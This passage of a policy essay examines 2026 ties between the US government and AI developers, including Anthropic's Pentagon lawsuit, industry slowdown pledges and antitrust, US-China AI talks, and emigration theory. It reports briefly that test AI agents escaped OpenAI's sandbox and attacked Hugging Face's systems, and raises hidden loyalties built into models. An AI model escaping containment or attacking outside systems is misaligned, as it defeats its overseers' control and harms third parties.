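The appeals court was much more deferential to the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block military tasks that the department considered necessary and authorised. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but held that only its conduct mattered, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority also concluded that the department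 acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The dispute was still open in late November.

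Anthropic refused the government, stayed in business and won in one court. But the appeals ruling, if it stands, would let the department treat an openly stated limit on use as a security risk, which gives other suppliers a reason to avoid such limits. Within about a day of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for the department's classified networks, and said the agreement included protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not deprive the military of advanced AI, although the department expected removing Claude to take until 30 September, seven months after the order.

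### Contracts, stakes and promises

In July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The contracts are binding, but the sums are small for companies that earn billions of dollars a year. A government can gain more influence over them through its control of exports, data-center approvals and access to other customers.

Ownership would give officials a more direct interest in a company's success. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already promised. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. That month Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, so the government stood to profit from exports that its officials license. None of these three companies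 is a leading developer of AI models. A stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would be a stronger sign that government and AI developers were merging, because the government could lose money by restraining the company.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on how their models behave. Signing was voluntary and the agreement seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*

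A meeting on 3 December set some deadlines for the Accord, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding, although Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. For now, a company that breaks its promise risks displeasing the president but apparently would not be fined.

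Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its members include Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter gives it 120 days to report on AI's risks and the consequences of excessive regulation. It will also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches. It is therefore mainly an advisory and coordinating body, and as of early October nothing the White House had released gave it power to enforce the Accord.

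Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that the Justice Department set up a related task force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud. Prosecutors have legal powers that Clayton's group lacks, but the task force's stated purpose is to protect developers' technology rather than to supervise the developers.

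### Investigators, states, employees and voters

One of the Force's vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents and sue companies, which gives the executive branch some power over developers. But Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, and the Force that Ferguson helps lead reports to him. The opening of the inquiry doesn't show whether it will protect the public from the companies or give them another reason to please the president.

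Congress is more independent of the president. Axios reported in September that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Republicans also resisted both the administration and much of the industry in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

That vote left states free to act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Two Illinois laws govern particular uses of AI, prohibiting AI systems from providing therapy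 and employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

These laws give elected state governments some control over developers, regardless of the president's views. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court can strike it down and Congress can override it. The state laws also leave an important gap because they apply to companies, and a state generally cannot regulate how the federal government uses AI it has bought.

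Employees can resist from inside AI companies. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In March 2026 more than thirty employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic, a competitor, in court. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon, but the agreement went ahead. Such dissent works best when a company struggles to replace people who leave, and AI that can do research would make replacing them easier.

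Groups with little else in common also supported Anthropic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), and several trade associations backed the company in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

Democrats then took control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, winning at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, according to an early count by Novak in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*. From January, their committees will be able to demand documents from companies and officials. Engadget suggests that being close to the president could become an embarrassment for the companies. But even if Democrats won every race that was undecided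 in that count, they would lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they can investigate Trump's relationship with the developers but will have trouble changing it by law before he leaves office.

### How fusion would show

Watching what a government or a developer can still do against the other's wishes is more useful than judging whether a particular contract is too cosy, since people can disagree about that.

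The first thing to watch is whether developers can refuse government orders. Anthropic was able to decline to sell Claude on the department's terms, although the government then tried to stop much of its other business. Anthropic obeyed the June order on foreigners' access to its models, but this does not by itself show that government and developers have merged, since companies ought to follow lawful orders. It would be worrying if developers stopped contesting legally doubtful orders, or if courts stopped hearing their complaints. So far developers can refuse, but they risk losing other business, and whether that risk becomes too great depends partly on the appeals court.

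A model's behaviour depends partly on its training and partly on written instructions that most users never read. If only the executive and the developer can examine those instructions, a bias or hidden loyalty could persist through several elections. The appeals court worried that Anthropic might build unwanted limits into Claude, but citizens could equally worry about what the government asks a developer to build in. California requires companies to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they manage risks, but not the full instructions for every model. The Accord's auditors could look more closely, though the companies will hire them. Outside checks on model instructions look weaker than those in other areas, especially for classified systems.

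Rivals and courts also need AI comparable to the government's. Several American developers have models of similar ability, so a competitor can test another company's claims, and the government cannot keep everyone else far behind by controlling one company. Lin could reject the department's account of how Claude worked partly because Anthropic was in court to explain it. If citizens sued the government over a system it had built with the only leading developer, there might be no independent expert who understood the system as well as the defendants did. A single national project would therefore weaken courts even if judges kept their formal powers.

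The hardest sign to fake is whether a change of government also changes who controls AI systems. A new administration should be able to cancel contracts, read its predecessor's records and replace the people who can give AI systems orders. The midterms are a partial test because they changed only Congress. If companies answer congressional subpoenas and officials have to explain their private bargains, the election will have had some effect. The fuller test will come when a president from another party takes office and needs the previous president's suppliers, codes and data to govern.

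These signs suggest that, as of late 2026, the US executive and AI developers have close and growing ties but have not merged. Courts still rule against the federal government, states regulate without its permission, and at least one developer has publicly refused it. However, these checks apply to today's software, which officials can replace within months. A supplier whose models ran most of the government would be much harder to replace.

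### Democratic control or capture

State involvement can make AI more accountable, because voters can remove a president and his party but not the executives who decide what Claude or ChatGPT will do. On this view, the Pentagon was right to insist that a private company should not decide how the military operates, and Anthropic's limits were only a company policy that its owners could change. The appeals court expressed a similar concern in April, when it refused to suspend the "supply chain risk" designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

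This argument is persuasive about who should decide how a democracy fights, but less so about what happened to Anthropic, because the department could have found another supplier without threatening the company's unrelated business. "Lawful" is also a weak limit when technology changes faster than legislation. Existing surveillance law rests on the assumption that reading everyone's messages would take an impossible number of analysts. AI removes that obstacle, even though Congress never voted to allow such surveillance.

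Involvement can also be a form of capture, by either side. Developers might get weak rules in return for their support, or a president might protect developers who become obedient suppliers. Clayton has said he expects rules to emerge through dialogue, and has cited how financial regulators worked out risk models with banks. Officials can gain expertise they lack this way, but they can also come to see the industry's problems as their own. However, some developers have recently asked for binding federal regulation and Trump has refused, which suggests that companies are not simply dictating policy.

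The form of the government's involvement with AI developers is a better guide to whether they remain separate powers than the amount. A statute that gives every developer the same duties, with penalties that courts can review, lets a legislature control private power and leaves a record that the next legislature can revise. California's law mostly has this form. A private bargain with the president gives each company a reason to stay in his favour, and the public may never learn its terms. The Accord is better because it is public, but its promises still depend on the people who made them. To turn them into law in 2027, Congress would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

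## What the record of 2026 shows about cooperation among AI powers

AI developers could stay independent of their government and still stop acting as a check on one another. On 12 September 2026, leaders of three American developers publicly welcomed a proposal from a fourth to slow AI development together. Two weeks later, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. Cooperation like this might prevent a disaster, but it might also get a small group of incumbents used to protecting one another.

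### The call to slow down

In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped OpenAI's closed test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies, explains how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the incident to argue for restraint in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He also warned that developers were using AI to build better AI, so new models were arriving too fast for safety research to keep up. He proposed three steps to slow development without halting it.

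1. Independent evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. They would check its safety practices and report incidents as they happened, as government supervisors do inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. If a model could break into software without help, for example, its developer might have to pass certain safety checks before training it further or releasing it. The companies could also limit the computing power they used for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.
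3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, would agree on limits and let inspectors verify them.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied favourably the same day. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), they endorsed variations on the proposal, so they may not have accepted the same terms. As far as the public record shows, they did not agree on a limit, a date or a penalty.

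Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. According to Clubic, he argued that developers already have a strong reason to fix unsafe models, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. This is plausible when the product endangers the customer. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not ones it had bought, so OpenAI would not automatically have lost any customers because of Hugging Face's losses.

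Progress at the frontier has not visibly slowed since September, and by mid-November Anthropic itself had the highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis's index. But developers had probably begun work on the newest models before Amodei's essay, so any effect of the proposal might not show until 2027.

### The customers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In the complaint, they say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the replies to it. Their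 lead lawyer objects to "private self-serving agreements" that put AI safety under the companies' own control. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The plaintiffs also claim that the coordination began months before September (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in mid-September that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). His statement confirms earlier contact among three of the four companies, but not that they discussed how fast to develop AI.

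American courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as proof of an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need to show that the executives committed to something, not merely approved of an idea. They may also have trouble showing what their subscriptions would have been worth without a slowdown. But the experiments with typed chat showed that a bargain can work without being enforceable, and public essays and replies could serve the same purpose as the chat.

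The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other companies and have a private arbitrator decide the claims against it. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that by 16 November a judge had refused to separate the company from the suit. That decision does not settle whether any of the four companies broke the law.

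### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei had expected legal trouble, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate between developers or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption much broader than Amodei's waiver, one that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

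The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, including price-fixing and bare limits on output, without weighing the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits to competition with the harm. A court could treat a joint slowdown by AI companies as a limit on output, and their safety concerns would then probably not be a defense. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that a promise to slow down together would look far worse to a court than a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

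Good motives have failed as an antitrust defense before. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects partial protection. It guarantees that courts apply the rule of reason to them, and it limits the damages that companies may have to pay if they notify the government of the project. But it would be hard to describe a general slowdown as joint research.

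Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, opposes an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that it would protect established companies from newcomers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and using safety as a pretext to build a cartel. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

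The Justice Department has taken a milder position. Stanley Woodward, who heads its Antitrust Division, said existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. On 17 September he said none had asked. The department was considering an update to guidance from 2014, under which companies could share technical information about cyberattacks without much antitrust risk. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, also thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

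The 2014 guidance covers information such as the signature of a computer virus or a way to block it. AI developers could share reports of misuse and of weaknesses in their models in much the same way. But training budgets, release dates and the pace of development are closer to the decisions that competitors are supposed to make separately, as Mondaq points out. Guidance also describes only what the agencies are likely to prosecute. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs like the four subscribers could still sue.

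David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition. A disaster could shut down much of the industry, so avoiding one might leave customers with more AI in the long run. Lawrence relies on a doctrine that lets competitors accept a restriction if it is reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. His argument is persuasive when the danger is specific. For example, if several developers found that a type of model could escape their controls, they could reasonably hold it back until they had tested a solution. The argument is less persuasive for a general slowdown, because the companies would decide for themselves how great the risk was and how long to wait, while still earning money from their existing models.

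Cooperation on safety can also make products worse. Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust systems then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. AI developers could likewise turn a shared minimum standard into a maximum. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Antitrust Division, warns that an agreement to leave out safety measures could be illegal.

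In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted clearer guidance. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought competition law was the wrong tool and preferred direct regulation of AI, because the major developers had shown they would not avoid the risks on their own.

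### Washington and Beijing

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred term for AI) with China on the technology's risks and benefits. It said the next meeting would take place by November and that the two governments would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on communication during military crises.

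On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help both countries find dangerous behaviour, but if they came to rely on the same tests, a model with a flaw that those tests missed could pass in both.

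Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In the same sentence he said AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", which is a narrower commitment (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

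China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported a broader and vaguer statement. Xi said the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This statement also covers civilian AI, but it contains no specific promise about weapons. According to the Chinese account, both sides also pledged to cooperate more on AI. The United States had not published its own account by the following day, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, so the more specific commitment rests on Bessent's television interview. That commitment has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

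The talks have not ended the dispute over chips, and the United States issued its new rule on foreign data centers three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's suspension of its export ban on minerals such as gallium and germanium was due to expire at the end of November, so it could respond by limiting supplies. Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Zhu Feng, a Chinese scholar of international relations, said the summit would not change the American decision to compete strategically with China.

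### Four tests for collusion

Rivals who want to entrench themselves need an arrangement that each gains more by keeping than by breaking. To judge whether they have one, it helps to ask whether they gain by excluding others, whether they can observe who is complying, whether they punish members who don't comply, and whether they can keep newcomers out.

| | Gain from exclusion | Observable compliance | Punishment | Newcomers kept out |
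|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | No | Yes, where a company admits them | Only bad publicity | No |
| Joint limits on AI development (proposed) | Possibly | Partly | None announced | Not yet |
| US–China incident channel | No | Poorly, since each side chooses what to report | None announced | No |
| US–China pledge on military AI | No | Hardly at all | None announced | No |

Joint limits on development come closest to collusion. If the leading companies trained new models less often, they would save money and could sell their existing models for longer. But Meta and Chinese developers could then catch up and take their customers, so a slowdown would stay profitable only if outsiders also slowed down or could not compete. Rivals can see when a company releases a model, but they cannot easily see how it uses AI in its own research. Evaluators inside each company could provide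 that information. Having them there is harmless by itself, but it could make a cartel easier to run if they passed details of one company's plans to another.

The tests on observation and punishment indicate how long an agreement is likely to last, but not whom it serves. A good safety agreement also needs monitoring and penalties, because nobody would be much safer under a limit that companies could secretly ignore or break without consequences.

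A serious safety agreement has to cover new companies too, because one with a model as capable as OpenAI's could cause the same accidents. The agreement would shield incumbents from competition if they could stop a newcomer from building such a model even after it met the same conditions as everyone else, or if they designed tests that only a very large company could afford.

The pledge on military AI is hard to monitor and lacks a clear penalty for violations, so it is a weak safety measure and is also unlikely to entrench anyone. Outsiders usually can't tell whether an officer considered a target carefully or approved a machine's choice in two seconds. Each government could retaliate for a broken promise by withholding chips or minerals, but neither has said it would do so to enforce an AI agreement.

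Neither government's account of Shenzhen includes a commitment to protect the other's rulers, return dissidents, stop criticism across the border or jointly deny AI to other countries. Xinhua reported that Trump said the United States does not support independence for Taiwan. That could matter if it were part of a division of spheres of influence, but American presidents have used the same words for decades. The governments could still have made a secret bargain, or a tacit one that left no text. The public record therefore shows only that the leading AI powers have begun to discuss restraint and have not visibly entrenched one another. The chip dispute suggests that their governments are still trying to gain at each other's expense.

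Trump, who has about two years left in office, told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". An understanding that depends on two leaders' friendship may end when one of them leaves, which makes it a poor basis for either permanent control or lasting safety.

### Terms that would make cooperation easier to undo

A sunset date makes an agreement expire unless its members renew it. How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the renewal process. If members had a 90% chance of renewing a one-year limit each time, the limit would have a 59% chance of surviving five renewals. If it renewed automatically and failed to do so only 1% of the time, that chance would be 95%. A stronger rule would end the agreement unless its members published new evidence that the danger remained and an outside body accepted that evidence.

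Open membership would let any developer that meets published conditions join, including foreign companies and those that release open-weight models. The conditions should depend on what a model can do, so that a small company with a modest model doesn't have to pay for tests designed for the most dangerous models. Amodei's second step would be open only to developers in democracies, and he wants to preserve the American lead over China. That may be sensible for security, but it would leave China outside an agreement that American companies had written.

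Outside review would let someone other than the members decide whether a restriction was still necessary. American developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. They could also share only technical safety information and keep deciding separately when to release models. The White House Accord's auditors might check some of this, though reviewers independent of the companies would be more credible. Courts should remain able to hear complaints from customers and excluded competitors, so any antitrust exemption should not be broad enough to prevent this.

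Governments can write sunset dates and open membership into a treaty, but no court could force the United States or China to honour them. Their own legislatures, journalists and citizens would have to notice when a temporary agreement had become permanent. This would be easier if both governments published the same text, which they did not do after Shenzhen.

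## Whether people could still leave when only a few powers exist

Citizens who cannot stop their rulers from making a bad bargain may still be able to move to a country that stayed out of it. Exit means leaving one jurisdiction or provider for another, rather than staying and protesting. It protects the person who leaves, and it may restrain a government that wants to keep its workers and taxpayers. Both effects require somewhere else to go, and in a world with two AI powers there is only one other power.

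### Exit, voice and the number of places to go

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what. People who speak up can explain the problem, but doing so takes effort and sometimes courage. Loyalty makes people put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work.

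Exit can also weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who would have complained loudest switched to lorries, and the state covered the railways' losses, so managers had little reason to improve. Hirschman also noticed that competition can suit several bad producers at once. If their products share a fault, unhappy customers keep switching between them and never put lasting pressure on any. Discontented citizens could likewise keep moving between two AI powers with the same failing.

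Charles Tiebout had made a more optimistic case for exit in 1956. In his model, towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, and each household moves to the town that suits it best. Nobody has to vote, because people show what they want by where they live. The model assumes that:

- there are many towns to choose from
- households can move freely and know what each town offers
- their income does not depend on where they live
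- one town's services do not affect people in another
- each town has an ideal size, and towns below it try to attract residents.

A world with a few AI powers would violate nearly all of these assumptions. Moving from China to the United States takes a visa, a new job and usually a new language. The small towns in Tiebout's model also want more residents, but a country whose AI systems do most of the work may not.

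The number of alternatives matters a great deal if they make separate decisions. Suppose that k other powers might admit someone, each with probability a, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

If a, the chance that any one alternative would accept a person, is 0.3, the person has a 30% chance of being accepted somewhere with one alternative and a 97% chance with ten. But the alternatives might coordinate their refusals. If there is a 50% chance that they have all agreed to turn this person away, and they otherwise decide independently, both chances halve.

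Countries can also end up refusing the same people without agreeing to. Suppose every country wants only engineers, so that 30% of people are welcome everywhere and the other 70% nowhere. The average chance of admission to any one country is still 30%, but adding more countries doesn't improve anyone's chance of getting in somewhere.

| Other powers | Independent decisions | 50% chance of a joint refusal | Same people welcome everywhere |
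|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 38% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 49% | 30% |

These figures assume that the home government lets people leave. If it gives permission only 10% of the time, people have a legal way out less than 10% of the time, even with ten independent alternatives.

### East Germany before and after the Wall

East Germans had no trouble getting into another country, because West Germany gave them citizenship automatically. Their chance of leaving depended almost entirely on their own government.

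East Germany at first allowed free exit, partly to get rid of former Nazis, according to *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023). Over the next dozen years 2.7 million people left, about 15% of the 1949 population, and the young and well educated were especially likely to go. Officials warned that the losses endangered the country's industrial plans, and in 1961 its leader, Walter Ulbricht, persuaded the Soviet Union to support building the Berlin Wall. The government responded to mass emigration to a freer and richer rival by closing the border instead of reforming.

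But the border was never completely closed. From 1962 to 1988 the government authorised about 25,000 people a year to emigrate, more than five times as many as left illegally. In 1976 the interior minister said privately that people with "a hostile, negative attitude" who kept trying to leave should be allowed to go.

Michel and colleagues analyzed 540 files on applications to leave from East Berlin that were open at some point in the 1980s. Some files recorded active opposition, such as joining a protest or contacting a Western journalist. On a first application, active opponents were about 12 percentage points more likely than others to get permission to leave, a relative increase of about half. They were also about 15 points more likely to face surveillance or prison for applying.

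Michel and colleagues have a good explanation for why the government rewarded and punished the same people. If opposition alone had earned an exit permit, people who merely wanted to leave would have had a reason to start protesting. Punishment discouraged everyone except the most determined opponents, whom the government most wanted gone. The effect of opposition on approval was nearly three times as large among people on their fourth or later application as among first-time applicants.

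The government was less willing to lose people it needed. Professionals were less than half as likely as unemployed applicants to be approved. People over sixty had about a 60% chance of approval, compared with one in four for everyone else. Officials often offered applicants better housing or work if they withdrew, and professionals were less likely to be punished for applying. This partly supports the prediction that governments treat people better when they fear losing skilled workers, but the applicants won only personal favours, and the law stayed the same for everyone else.

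The files cover only applicants in one city, and they record opposition as officials saw it. They are still unusually direct evidence, because most studies of emigration have data only on people who left.

### Flight and protest in 1989

East Germany's allies, including Hungary, had been coordinating their refusals to let East Germans leave for the West. Hungary had agreed in 1969 not to let them cross its border to the West without their government's permission. When it suspended that agreement in September 1989, tens of thousands left through Austria.

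Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) revised his earlier view that exit (leaving) and voice (speaking out) mostly work against each other. In East Germany they combined to bring down the government. The flight of East Germans abroad showed that the state was losing its authority, which encouraged people at home to protest. Bleiker's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (1993) also names mass flight and mass demonstrations as the two main causes of the collapse.

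The people leaving and the people protesting did not always get along. In Leipzig some demonstrators chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here", and in September a newspaper reported that the two groups had marched separately. Activists later told Hirschman that the second slogan could also mean "You won't get rid of us". On 9 November, as crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall, officials were still trying to get rid of their opponents by letting them leave. They told the commander of one crossing to let the more aggressive people through with a stamp that would prevent their return, but the crowds were far too large for this to work.

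### When leaving strengthens the government

Smaller and more controlled emigration had the opposite effect. In 1984 the government let tens of thousands of people leave, many of them opponents, and opposition groups lost so many members that some could not function for a time. Places with more emigration during the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim reported in 2003 that emigration from a district encouraged protest up to a point, then reduced it. News of people fleeing could embolden people everywhere, but towns that had lost their organisers were less able to protest.

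Lueders (2021), in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, adds that a difficult application process helps a government identify potential troublemakers, whom it can then release, repress or buy off. Letting some people leave is risky for the government because it makes others want to follow. Applications quadrupled after the releases of 1984.

Rulers may even help each other remove opponents. Hirschman wrote in 1970 that Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile and had generously granted asylum to one another's. He called this almost a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". Rival AI powers could therefore entrench each other by returning dissidents, or by accepting them if the exiles then lost touch with people at home.

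Exiles' influence at home seems to depend on where they go. Michael Miller and Margaret Peters studied this in *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (2018), using half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries. Rulers choose their emigration policies partly for political reasons, so comparing actual emigration with political change could be misleading. Miller and Peters instead used geography and social and economic conditions to predict how many people would leave and where they would go. Autocracies whose emigrants went disproportionately to democracies were more likely to democratise, and their rulers restricted emigration in response. Where more people were expected to leave for economic reasons, autocratic governments were more likely to survive and allowed more freedom to leave.

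The two researchers found a similar split in *Emigration and Political Contestation*, which covers 1960 to 2010. Emigration generally reduced political violence, protests and strikes. But larger flows from autocracies to democracies could increase non-violent protest back home, which the researchers attribute to emigrants spreading democratic norms and methods of peaceful opposition. Being near rich democracies might also affect a country's politics in other ways, such as through trade and television. Still, the pattern suggests that a second power as authoritarian as the first would do little for reform, because critics could move there without picking up new ideas to send home.

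AI could also give rulers less reason to want people to stay. East Germany built the Berlin Wall because it needed its engineers and doctors. A government whose AI systems could replace them would lose little if they left, so they would win fewer concessions by threatening to leave. It could let its critics go, or keep them at home under surveillance if it feared what they might say abroad. Other countries would also have less economic reason to admit emigrants.

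### Limits on leaving today

Seventy-nine percent of autocracies restrict emigration, compared with 4% of democracies, according to *Emigration Policy Under Authoritarianism and Incentives to Break the Law*, a research brief from Stanford University's CDDRL. Over the past fifteen years or so, about two thirds of autocracies have used exit visas, no-travel lists or passport controls. Michel and colleagues expect governments to use social media and surveillance data to decide who gets a passport or boards a plane. East Germany needed an application, two interviewers and often years of delay to learn how determined someone was to emigrate. AI could estimate this before the person had told anyone they wanted to leave.

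People who leave may still not be safe. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 1,219 physical attacks on exiles and emigrants between 2014 and 2024, including killings, abductions, detentions and unlawful deportations. It attributed them to 48 governments, acting in 103 countries. Its earlier count for 2014 to 2021 was 735. Some of the increase may come from better detection, but the count leaves out online threats, spyware and pressure on relatives at home, which are probably much more common. Host governments often help with detentions and deportations, so a country may admit a dissident and later hand them back.

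AI specialists also face restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. The United States does not generally stop its AI researchers from travelling, but since October 2022 its citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help make advanced chips in China. Both governments thus limit how freely experts can take their skills to the rival, and these experts include some of the people whose departure would hurt each country most.

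Both countries have also been selective about whom they let in. In September 2025 President Trump issued an order, initially for one year, requiring a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. His administration then cut the annual refugee limit from 125,000 to 7,500 for the year to September 2026. In October 2025 China introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates that does not require an employer's invitation. An elderly critic of either government may therefore be unable to move to the other country, even if a talented programmer could choose between them.

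### Leaving a country and leaving an AI provider

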